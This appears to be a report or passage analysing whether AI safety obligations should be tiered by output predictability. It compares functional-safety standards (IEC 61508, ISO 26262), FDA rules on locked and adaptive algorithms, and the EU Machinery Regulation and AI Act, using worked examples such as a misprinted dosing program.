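# Is output predictability a sound basis for tiering AI safety obligations?

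## What predictable output means and how safety engineers classify failures

AI safety rules commonly sort systems into tiers, each with its own set of safety duties. The developer of a high-tier product may have to test and document a great deal, or pay an independent body to examine the product before sale, while the developer of a low-tier product may have to do almost nothing. One property that could determine a system's tier is the predictability of its output, and some rules do require more of systems whose behaviour varies or changes than of systems that are fixed and repeatable. Predictability is an appealing criterion because an inspector can check a fixed product once and expect the result to hold, but it may not indicate how dangerous a system is.

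A hypothetical hospital program computes a drug dose by multiplying the patient's weight by a constant, but a programmer has typed 1.0 milligrams per kilogram instead of 0.1. A 20-kilogram child who should get 2 milligrams gets 20 at every visit. A hypothetical chatbot gives sleep advice that changes each time in both content and wording. It may suggest less coffee on one occasion and a darker bedroom on another, but none of the advice hurts anyone. A rule that put light duties on repeatable systems and heavy duties on variable ones would regulate the dosing program less strictly than the chatbot, even though the dosing program overdoses children.

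The example is slanted. Nobody designs a tier scheme around a known misprint, and this one is easy to catch because a pharmacist who works out one dose by hand has in effect checked them all. But the pair does show that repeatability is distinct from safety. It also shows that "predictable" needs defining before anyone can argue about it, because people use the word for at least five different properties.

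### Five meanings of "predictable"

The strictest kind of predictability is determinism, which means the same input always gives the same output. The dosing program is deterministic, but the chatbot isn't, because chatbots usually pick each next word partly at random.

Output variance is how much the outputs differ when someone runs the same input repeatedly. It is a matter of degree, so a system can be non-deterministic and still vary very little. For example, a route planner that picks at random between two equally fast roads is not deterministic, but the choice doesn't affect travel time. The amount of variance also depends on what one measures. The sleep chatbot's wording varies a good deal, but whether its advice does harm doesn't change.

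*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures one version of this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The method is to run each task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds in half its attempts, 0.64 if it succeeds in nine out of ten, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The measure is designed not to depend on accuracy, because an accuracy figure cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. A high consistency score therefore does not show that a system is safe, and the misprinted dosing formula would get full marks. The paper measures safety separately, from how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the results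 are, and leaves it out of the overall reliability score so that averaging cannot hide a rare catastrophe.

A third property is the absence of learning after release. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, distinguish offline learning, which uses a frozen set of training data, from online learning, which uses data that the system acquires in operation. They confined their study to offline learning as a reasonable first step towards certification. Freezing a model does not make it deterministic, however. A chatbot whose developer has stopped all training can still answer differently each time. A spam filter that retrains every night, on the other hand, may be deterministic all day long and yet let through on Wednesday a message that it would have blocked on Tuesday. (The US Food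 and Drug Administration's term "locked" bundles determinism and the absence of learning together.)

A product can also change while its model stays fixed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a deployed AI system as a combination of model, data, tools, memory and human oversight. It gives the example of an assistant for maintenance technicians that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and the technician follows it, although no single component appears to have broken. The paper therefore holds that evidence of reliability expires when any one of the model, the document collection or the chain of tools changes.

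People also call a system predictable when they can forecast what it will do, which determinism does not guarantee. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a string of characters by fixed arithmetic, but nobody can tell how changing one comma will alter the string without running the function. Users of large neural networks can be in a similar position. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes the outputs of AI systems as often having a reputation for being non-predictable or probabilistic, "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". People can also make forecasts about systems that are not deterministic. Nobody can predict the next number on a roulette wheel, but a casino can forecast its yearly takings rather well.

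Writers on AI safety seem to disagree about whether AI is deterministic, mostly because they apply the word to different things. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) refers to the non-deterministic behaviour of machine-learning models, while Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, meaning governed partly by chance. Training can involve chance even when the trained model is a fixed calculation, and the results of a fixed calculation can look random to someone who sees only a few of them. A rule that imposes duties on "non-deterministic AI" without specifying training or the trained model will cover different systems depending on who reads it.

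The last property is confidence that matches accuracy, which statisticians call calibration. If a system attaches 80% confidence to a batch of answers, about 80% of them should be right. Rabanser and colleagues call this "predictability" and use "consistency" for sameness from run to run. Pan and colleagues also list consistency and predictability as separate things to measure. An X-ray classifier could be deterministic but badly calibrated, giving the same reading of the same image every time with 99% confidence while being right on only seven images in ten. A weather service can be well calibrated without being able to tell anyone whether it will rain on a given day. If it rains on about 30% of the days when the service forecasts a 30% chance, users know how far to rely on that forecast.

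Calibration is useful for safety because an operator can send low-confidence cases to a human, but it is not quite enough for that purpose. A system that assigned 80% confidence to every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its user could not tell which answers to distrust. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the degree to which a system is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

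### Random and systematic failures

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems, railway signals and flight controls have for decades had to decide how much checking a piece of equipment needs. Their discipline is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. In a chemical plant, it covers the sensor, controller and valve that shut down a reactor when the pressure climbs, but not the dangers of the reactor itself. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The second edition, published in 2010, is still current. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

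IEC 61508 divides failures into random and systematic. On first reading, this resembles the distinction that a predictability tier needs. Ladkin (2018) reproduces both definitions, with their notes, from Part 4 of the standard in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers.

A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from physical degradation of the hardware, such as corroding contacts, insulation breaking down or a capacitor drying out. Since equipment contains many parts that degrade at different speeds, failures occur at unpredictable times but at a predictable rate. An operator with 10,000 relays may have good reason to expect about twenty failures next year without knowing which relays will fail. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* describes the rate as constant during a component's useful life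 but changing during early burn-in and final wear-out. Ladkin warns that "random" in this phrase does not have the meaning that probability theorists give it, but means "that your kit breaks."

A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors. Replacing the unit with an identical one usually doesn't help, because the replacement has the same flaw. Engineers can reproduce the failure by simulating its cause. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, by a functional-safety engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, lists typical causes, including a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one, a missing requirement, poor verification and a software bug. Under a note to the definition, any failure of a safety-related system that is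 not a random hardware failure is systematic.

These terms are counterintuitive. Engineers can predict the rate of random failures "with reasonable accuracy", according to another note, while systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted", even though they follow deterministically from a cause. The cause lies dormant until particular circumstances trigger it, and nobody has a table of how often those circumstances occur. Anyone who knew them well enough to make one would normally remove the flaw. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, from the safety consultancy exida, the standards committees also reasoned this way when they decided to count random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones. They held that a design problem does not belong in a failure rate because engineers can permanently fix it.

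All software failures are systematic under this scheme. As Carrone (2016) points out in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, software does not wear out, so any fault in it was there from the start. Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from the Ariane 4, tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format that could not hold a value so large, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit had shut down too, because it ran the same software on the same flight data. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. If the cause had been a burnt-out chip, a backup would very likely have saved the mission, since two sound chips seldom burn out at the same time.

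AI systems can have both random hardware failures and systematic failures. The chips that run a neural network corrode and overheat like any others, so ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats random hardware failure as a hazard for AI. But if the chips work properly and the model still gives a wrong answer, nothing has degraded, so by elimination the failure is systematic. This holds even for a chatbot that chooses its words by random sampling and gives the wrong answer one time in fifty. Whether engineers can still estimate a dependable rate for such errors is disputed, and this report discusses that question with the case for tiers based on measured failure rates.

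Systematic failures need not be repeatable. Khlaaf's example of a systematic software failure is the race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same piece of data at the same time and the result depends on which gets to it first. Suppose an infusion pump has two processes that each add the drug they have delivered to a shared running total. The total is 10 milligrams, and each process has just delivered 2. Normally one process reads 10 and writes 12, and then the other reads 12 and writes 14. Occasionally the second process reads the total before the first has finished writing. In that case both read 10 and write 12, so the pump's record shows 12 milligrams when it has delivered 14.

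How often this happens depends on timing. If each process updates the total once a second, each update takes a millionth of a second, and the two drift against each other at random, the updates will overlap about twice in a million seconds, or once in six days. A nurse will see the pump work for most of a week and then miscount for no visible reason, and a technician who repeats the same steps will see nothing wrong. The failure is still systematic because its cause is a design flaw. A new circuit board will not fix it, but a lock that makes one process wait for the other will. A tester who forces the updates into the order that causes the miscount can reproduce it every time. The "deterministic way" in the IEC definition therefore links the failure to the full set of conditions, including timing, rather than to the user's visible input alone.

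A random hardware failure can produce repeatable behaviour. When a memory cell wears out and sticks at one value, the failure is random because nobody could have predicted when it would happen, but from then on the cell corrupts the same calculation in the same way. Engineers call a failure random if it comes from decay and systematic if it comes from human error in making or using the product. Either kind can produce behaviour that repeats or behaviour that doesn't, so the distinction does not support using a predictability test to set AI safety tiers.

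The line between random and systematic failures is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The Analog Devices engineer observes that when the company examines a "random" chip failure, it may find that a wider track or a denser piece of metal would have prevented it, which makes it sound like a design fault. Measurement noise is also hard to classify. A depth camera whose readings scatter by 10 millimetres will sometimes misplace a person who stands near a protected zone. These errors seem random, since an engineer can calculate how often they will happen, but they are also close to the definition of a systematic failure, since a designer could have removed the problem by choosing a sensor with half the scatter. The engineer suspects that the question is academic because IEC 61508 has techniques for both categories. That seems fair for ordinary machinery. The question may matter more for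 a chatbot that picks its words at random, because the random selection is also a design choice and the category determines which kind of evidence the developer has to provide.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable a protective function has to be, on a scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The level applies to a function, such as "close the valve when the pressure passes the limit", and through it to the equipment that performs the function. Engineers choose the level by assessing the hazard. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traffic lights at a crossing could require SIL 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft would need SIL 4.

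Each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities. Carrone gives one set of bands for functions that operate only when needed and another for functions that operate continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
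| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

An emergency valve at SIL 1 may fail to close between one time in a hundred and one time in ten. At SIL 4 it may fail at most once in 10,000 calls. The columns for low-demand and continuous operation express roughly the same standard, though their numbers look far apart. IEC 61508 counts a function as low-demand if it is called on no more than once a year. At one call a year, one failure in 10,000 calls is one failure in 10,000 years. A year has roughly 10⁴ hours, so that is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band for continuous operation.

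Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets these numbers. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault that would keep it from closing, on average once in a million hours, and a technician tests it once a year. A fault will on average go unnoticed for half the interval between tests, or about 4,380 hours. The chance that the valve is out of order when the pressure rises is therefore about 4,380 in a million, or 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band. A second valve would reduce it much further if the two fail independently. The calculation depends on a fault rate that somebody has measured, or at least estimated from similar parts.

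Software offers no such rate to start from. Testing could supply one in principle, but Carrone judges that it would take an impracticably long time to reach high confidence. At the upper end of the table, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour means one failure in more than 11,000 years of running. For software, the level therefore sets how strictly the developers must work. At SIL 1 they need sound basic practice: a quality system, repeatable and documented procedures, thorough verification, a record of decisions and results, and independent assessment. Each higher level adds rigour, and tables in the standard match methods to levels. Part 6 of the standard, from IEC (2010), reflects this split between hardware and software, with one annex giving a method for quantifying certain hardware failures and another giving worked examples of the software tables for SIL 2 and SIL 3.

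Carrone acknowledges that the match between methods and levels rests on value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim, and that developers can follow every prescribed method and still miss the target. Even if they met it, they could not prove that they had. The methods do provide more confidence in the software. Two components of the same SIL 3 shutdown system can therefore carry the same label on quite different grounds, the valve because of a calculated probability and the controller's program because of how people wrote and checked it.

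The prescribed methods fit machine learning poorly because they assume that programmers write code to a specification. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the selection of training data replaces the specification, so a reviewer cannot trace the model's behaviour to individual statements. The document therefore adds methods to the catalogue, and it recognises a class of AI technology for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

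Safety engineers set a system's level by the danger it poses, and may then require its code to be predictable. The recommendations Carrone takes from the standard for software in safety functions include limits on ambiguous constructs and on asynchronous ones, which run without a common clock and so give rise to race conditions. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. A flight-control program has to be deterministic because its level is high, and being deterministic does not lower that level.

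## The case for heavier duties on less predictable systems

One reason to want determinism in flight-critical software is that it is easier to gather evidence about a program that repeats itself. The same reasoning supports basing safety tiers on predictability. If a regulator wants equal confidence in every product that could hurt someone, developers whose systems vary or change will have to do more work to provide it. Heavier duties would require that extra work, and they need not assume that these systems are more dangerous. A supporter of this view can agree that the misprinted dosing program is worse than the sleep chatbot, and add that a single hand calculation was enough to expose the misprint.

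The rules discussed below leave much of this reasoning unstated, so its strongest form is a reconstruction from those rules and from engineering papers.

### What repeatability makes easier

If the dosing program accepts weights from 1 to 150 kilograms in steps of a tenth, it has 1,491 possible inputs. A tester can run them all in a few seconds and compare the answers with a table, which will reveal every wrong dose if the program is deterministic. But suppose the program is not deterministic and, for some weights, gives a wrong dose once in a thousand runs. A single pass will almost certainly miss any particular one of those weights. The chance of *n* clean runs at a faulty weight is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only after 2,995 runs. Testing every weight to that standard takes about 4.5 million runs instead of 1,491.

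That large reduction in testing is possible only when the list of inputs is short. A grey picture of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms, which is too many to test, so the tester of a camera system has to use a sample. If the tester only wants to know the average failure rate in typical use, determinism does not reduce the sample needed. If one run on each of 299 inputs drawn at random from typical use produces no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, whether or not the system is deterministic.

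Repeatability helps more once something has gone wrong. A developer who can trigger a fault at will can change the code, recreate the same conditions and see whether the fault has gone. If the fault appears once in a thousand runs, one clean run after the repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked, and the developer needs thousands of runs to check it. A repair to the infusion pump that miscounts once in six days would be slow to check for the same reason.

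Systems that learn are harder to retest after a change. When a programmer edits one function in ordinary software, colleagues can trace which other functions depend on it and retest those, but retraining a neural network may change every parameter in it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), a paper on fitting such components to functional-safety standards, notes that engineers cannot analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail. The cautious approach is to treat each retrained model as a new product and repeat all the tests, which becomes expensive if the model is retrained every night.

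Accident investigators have similar reasons to prefer a system that gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a camera system fails to detect a worker's gloved hand and a press closes on it. If the system is deterministic and the image was saved, an investigator can replay the image and reproduce the failure, then brighten the image or change the colour of the glove to see which change makes the system detect the hand. If the system varies from run to run, a different result might be due to the glove or to chance, and the investigator would need many repetitions to tell which.

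Replaying an image through a model shows what the model does with it but not why. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, pointed out in *Sichere Maschinen* (2021) that the designers of complex machine-learning systems often cannot explain their systems' behaviour satisfactorily even after the event. KAN regarded this as a serious problem for any manufacturer that wanted to use such a system to keep people away from moving parts, because manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of what they sell. Even a perfectly repeatable neural network can have this problem, although repeatability gives investigators a useful place to start.

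The best argument for this view probably comes from certification. A certificate is useful only if the product customers run next year still behaves like the one the inspector tested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that a provider can show that a high-risk system complies with the European Union's AI Act in two ways, through an internal check or an assessment by an outside body. Both assume that testing the system at one point in time can show that its behaviour will stay within the limits assessed. But if a system keeps learning after sale, its behaviour changes by design.

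The Act offers a partial solution. If a provider describes planned changes at the first assessment, those changes don't require another assessment. But a provider might allow a detector's alarm threshold to drift between two stated values without knowing where it will settle. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the European Commission has yet to address whether drift that is bounded but unpredictable counts as foreseen.

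A regulator might also prefer predictability tiers for practical reasons. Estimating how much harm a new product could do takes judgement, and measuring its failure rate takes data that may not exist yet. But the developer knows from the start whether the product is designed to keep learning after sale. Heavier duties on systems that keep learning also give developers who could build the product either way a reason to choose the version that is easier to check.

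### IEC 61508 and software that corrects its own faults

Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists predictability of behaviour among the properties that a software architecture should have, along with simplicity and a design that engineers can verify and test (Table C.2). It also advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction in safety software at safety integrity levels (SIL) 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 (Table A.2). Developers may still use a technique that the standard advises against, but they have to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

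The entry in Table A.2 covers only software that works out a response to a fault while the equipment is running. It does not rule out AI in every safety function. *Safety design concepts* attributes the advice to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself during operation. Suppose the controller of a chemical reactor loses its pressure sensor and uses a learned rule to estimate the pressure from the temperature instead. That may be a clever response, but the plant is now running in an arrangement that nobody tested.

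The paper goes further and interprets the functional-safety standards as forbidding or strongly discouraging two things that come with machine learning: probabilistic behaviour in safety requirements, and learning that reconfigures the system. If this reading is right, the standards' restrictions cover both output that varies and systems that change. However, Table A.2 itself mentions only fault correction.

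Neither table uses predictability to set the level. As with flight-critical software, it is something that a dangerous application demands of its code.

The third edition will probably handle AI differently. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects it in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*. Britain's standards body, BSI, has put out a draft for comment as *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*. Its scope sorts AI into three "software technology classes", following the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Existing safety standards can deal with class I. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, while for class III nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

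A companion draft from BSI covers class I on its own, but covers class II only together with the extra requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification was unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS).

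The classes depend on whether engineers know how to show that a technology is safe enough. This criterion is closer to the argument from evidence than to determinism. A neural network that gives the same output every time can still fall into class II or III if nobody can trace its behaviour to a specification.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

The best-known distinction between fixed and changing AI comes from American medical regulation. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it does not change with use and "provides the same result each time the same input is applied to it". An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns, for example from new patient records, and then an update puts the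 new version into use. After that, the same input may produce a different output.

The FDA had by then cleared or approved several AI-based medical products, which typically contained only locked algorithms. Manufacturers could still improve a locked product, but changes beyond the original authorisation would probably need another review before sale. Adaptive software does not fit that arrangement. Suppose the FDA clears a program that reads mammograms, and in January the program flags an image as suspicious. By June it has learned from the hospital's patients and classifies the same image as normal. The June answer may well be better, but the FDA has not reviewed the version that gave it.

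The FDA's examples of locked algorithms are static look-up tables, decision trees and "complex classifiers". A neural network with millions of parameters, whose reasoning nobody can follow, can therefore be as locked as a look-up table. The agency was asking whether the algorithm in use was still the one it had reviewed, not whether people could understand it or a doctor could guess its answer in advance.

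The FDA's paper used an international scheme with four risk categories, from I for the lowest to IV for the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition was and how much weight the software's information carried in the decision about care. Being locked did not lower a product's category. A locked program that diagnoses a critical condition belongs in category IV, while an adaptive one that only informs the management of a minor complaint belongs in category I. The agency described the range from locked to continuously learning as a second scale, and it thought common principles for managing data, retraining and evaluating performance could apply across that range.

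In a 2019 paper, the FDA proposed a different kind of supervision for adaptive products after clearance. Manufacturers would state in advance what might change in the software and how they would validate each change, an idea that later became the agency's change control plans. The paper imposed no duties, since the FDA issued it only to gather comments, and it warned that the full scheme might need new legislation.

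A chatbot with frozen weights that picks its words partly at random fits neither definition. It isn't locked, because the same question can get different answers, and it isn't adaptive, because it doesn't learn from use. The 2019 scale runs from fixed functions to continuous learning and has no obvious place for a system whose outputs vary while the system itself stays the same. A regulator who used "locked" to define a tier would have to decide whether the word requires the same output for the same input or only that the system doesn't change with use.

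### Self-evolving behaviour in machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and attaches a legal duty to a trait of this kind. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but for six categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to examine products. The European Parliament's list of these categories includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, though the compulsory assessment then covers only those systems. Minutes from the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers cannot avoid using a notified body for the six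 categories. For a second list of products, they can avoid it if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards.

The remaining four categories are removable devices that transmit mechanical power, the guards for those devices, vehicle servicing lifts, and cartridge-operated tools such as nail guns. None of these is known for evolving behavior. Nail guns are on the strictest list because of the harm they do to people when something goes wrong, so the list as a whole does not rank products by predictability.

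In recital 54, the European Union explains why it added self-evolving systems to its list, and comes close to arguing outright for the view that this section reconstructs. According to the recital, the older list was based on the risks of a product's intended use or foreseeable misuse, or on its critical protective function, but new ways of building machinery may bring higher risks "regardless of such intended use". Systems with self-evolving behaviour were added because of "characteristics such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which might considerably increase both the probability and the severity of harm. The EU therefore assigns a heavier duty because of how a system works. However, it does so only for systems that perform a safety function, and output variance is not among the four characteristics it names.

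Most machine-learning models do all their learning before sale and then run with fixed parameters. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers these models.

Under Recital 55, compulsory outside assessment of safety software should apply only to systems with self-evolving behaviour, not to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and merely carries out automated functions that somebody programmed. A frozen neural network fits neither description well, because it can no longer learn, but nobody exactly programmed its function.

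In their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at the firm Osborne Clarke, take the narrow view that the provisions do not cover a system that is fully trained and no longer developing. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view that a model trained before sale and then fixed is still covered, because the risks come from the nature of learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. For example, a frozen network that monitors a production line for anomalies will respond to patterns that were not in its training data. Intertek attributes its interpretation partly to unnamed experts.

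Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Intertek sells compliance services for the Machinery Regulation, and more products would need them on the broad reading. Launer and Karrasch advise machine builders, who would generally prefer fewer compulsory assessments. Gorenflos López (2025) takes neither side in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the machine builders' association VDMA. The presentation places software that can neither learn nor develop at one end of a range and software that can do both at the other, notes that many gradations are conceivable in between, and suggests that official guidance might settle the question.

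The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes itself in use, and recital 32 refers to risks that may arise during a product's life from "an intended evolution of its behaviour". But the stated reasons favour the broad reading, because freezing a network doesn't make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data. The narrow reading would also leave few systems in the category, since according to Intertek only a small share of AI applications keep learning in operation. This is some evidence for the broad reading but not decisive, because lawmakers sometimes write rules for rare things that worry them.

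The Commission's guide to the Regulation could narrow the disagreement, but the part on AI was not ready in November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission released four chapters (on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines) after its expert group endorsed them on 5 November. The editorial group had not fully agreed on its draft about AI-based safety functions, though the Commission still expected to publish the whole guide before the end of the year.

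Even a clear answer in the guide would not bind anyone. The European Commission told the expert group in April that the guide would be purely supportive. At the same meeting, in a discussion about seat belts, representatives of member states warned that courts would follow the legal text. A manufacturer that relies on the guide's definition of self-evolving behaviour likewise risks a court interpreting the legal text differently.

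### How the trait leads to high-risk status

Self-evolving behaviour can also affect whether an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise the two conditions in Article 6(1). The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that product must need third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(1) doesn't mention learning or variability, but the listed laws include the Machinery Regulation, under which self-evolving behaviour triggers third-party assessment.

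Suppose a manufacturer equips its own robot with a camera system that stops the arm when a person comes near, and the neural network behind the camera is frozen. On the broad reading, a notified body has to examine the system, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. On the narrow reading, neither consequence follows unless the robot belongs to another listed category, even though the danger to the worker is the same.

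High-risk status has mattered less for machinery since July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. High-risk systems in Section A products must meet the Act's own requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to Section B products, including the classification rule in Article 6(1). The Commission is to set AI requirements for machinery through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028.

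A self-evolving safety component can thus still be high-risk, but for now the label brings few duties. The Machinery Regulation itself requires the notified body's examination, regardless of the label.

### Change after release and variation between runs

One objection is that the FDA and the European Union were worried about products that change after release, which has little to do with output variance. If so, their rules don't support tiers based on output variance. The spam filter that retrains every night is adaptive in the FDA's sense, even if it is deterministic between updates. A frozen chatbot would not count as self-evolving on the narrow reading of the Machinery Regulation, even if someone gave it a safety function.

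Defenders can reply that randomness and self-updating cause the same problem for anyone who relies on a test. A nurse who enters the same readings on Monday and Friday and gets two different recommendations cannot tell whether the software picked at random or updated itself on Wednesday. Either way, the answer an inspector saw is a poor guide to the one the nurse will get. The FDA's definition of "locked" excludes both properties, and *Safety design concepts* interprets the functional-safety standards as discouraging both.

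This reply holds for the nurse but not for the inspector, who can measure variance before sale. Suppose a frozen chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain question in 2% of runs. Ten thousand runs will estimate that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, and the rate will stay the same as long as the model, its settings and the question do. If the system keeps learning, ten thousand runs describe only today's version, and the rate may be 5% a few months later. More testing before sale can deal with variance, though it adds expense. Change after sale calls for other duties, such as limits on what the system may alter or a new test after each update. A single tier for "unpredictable" systems would apply the same duties to both problems, although the remedy for one does little for the other.

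Evidence about a model can be hard to get even when the model is frozen. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), an avionics survey, expected no change to regulation as long as all learning took place offline. But it also found that existing standards gave too little guidance on how to fully demonstrate that a learned component conforms. No one can trace such a component to a specification, and it may have picked up unexpected behaviour in training that the usual checks neither measure nor prevent. If duties should be heavier where evidence is harder to get, a frozen neural network should carry more of them than a short hand-written program, even though both give the same output every time.

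## The case for setting tiers by possible harm and independence of action

On the second view of tiers, a system's duties should depend on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anyone can step in first. A product needs more evidence when its errors have worse consequences, so regulators need not be concerned if a developer can't say how often a neural network suggests bad names for kittens. On this view, the misprinted dosing program belongs in a high tier, even though it always gives the same answer, and the sleep chatbot belongs in a low one.

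The expected harm from one use of a system is *q* × *u* × *h*, where *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, *u* is the chance that nobody catches the wrong output before it takes effect, and *h* is the harm it then does. A supporter of harm-based tiers sets the tier from *u* and *h*. The tier then limits how large *q* may be or, where nobody can measure *q*, sets how hard the developer must work to keep it small.

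Suppose one in 1,000 doses proposed by a hospital program is wrong, and a pharmacist catches 19 out of 20 of these mistakes. One proposal in 20,000 then harms a patient. If the hospital stops using the pharmacist, patients get wrong doses twenty times as often, even though the program hasn't changed. The program would have to be wrong only once in 20,000 proposals to protect patients as well as before.

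The formula has no separate term for repeatability. Repeatability can help testers reduce *q* before sale, and it may help a pharmacist recognise a familiar mistake, which reduces *u*, but *q* and *u* already include those effects. The formula is crude because it treats enough sprained wrists as equivalent to a death, whereas most regulators would give severe outcomes extra weight.

### How engineers derive integrity levels from hazards

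Functional-safety engineers already set levels this way. Part 5 of IEC 61508 describes several methods for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL), and one of them is the risk graph, a branching diagram that engineers follow by answering four questions about a hazard:

- How bad could the consequence be? The choices are a minor injury, a serious permanent injury or one death, several deaths, and very many deaths.
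- How often are people in the danger zone? Either rarely to fairly often, or frequently to permanently.
- Could they avoid the harm once the danger arises? Either it is possible under certain conditions, or it is almost impossible.
- How likely is the hazardous event if nobody adds the safety function? The choices are very slight, slight and relatively high.

Suppose a function shuts off the gas to an industrial oven when the flame goes out, because gas could otherwise collect and explode. An explosion would probably kill one person, an operator stands beside the oven for most of the shift, nobody could get away in time, and the likelihood of an explosion is slight. In the standard's example graph, these conditions lead to SIL 2. If the gas has a strong smell and builds up slowly enough for the operator to leave, the level drops to SIL 1. If the oven instead stands in a crowded hall where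 an explosion would kill several people, the level rises to SIL 3.

None of the answers depends on what will perform the shut-off. The engineers could use a relay, a short program or, in principle, a neural network, and the function would still need SIL 2. They set the level first and then ask whether a given technology can reach it.

The method depends on judgement, which is a weakness. Each SIL allows a failure probability ten times lower than the one below it, so two teams that disagree about whether an operator could escape will set targets that differ by a factor of ten. The standard's graph is also only an illustration, and companies have to calibrate it to their own industry before they rely on it.

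Car makers use a related scheme from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 by how common the driving situation is, with E4 covering those that can take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. An event rated zero on any scale needs no safety level. For other events, the standard combines the ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

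A lane-keeping system could suddenly steer towards the next lane at motorway speed. People could die (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. If the designers limit the steering force so that at least 99% of drivers can hold the wheel straight, controllability becomes C1, the total falls to 8, and the level falls to B. A driverless taxi has no driver to hold the wheel, so the force limit would not lower its level.

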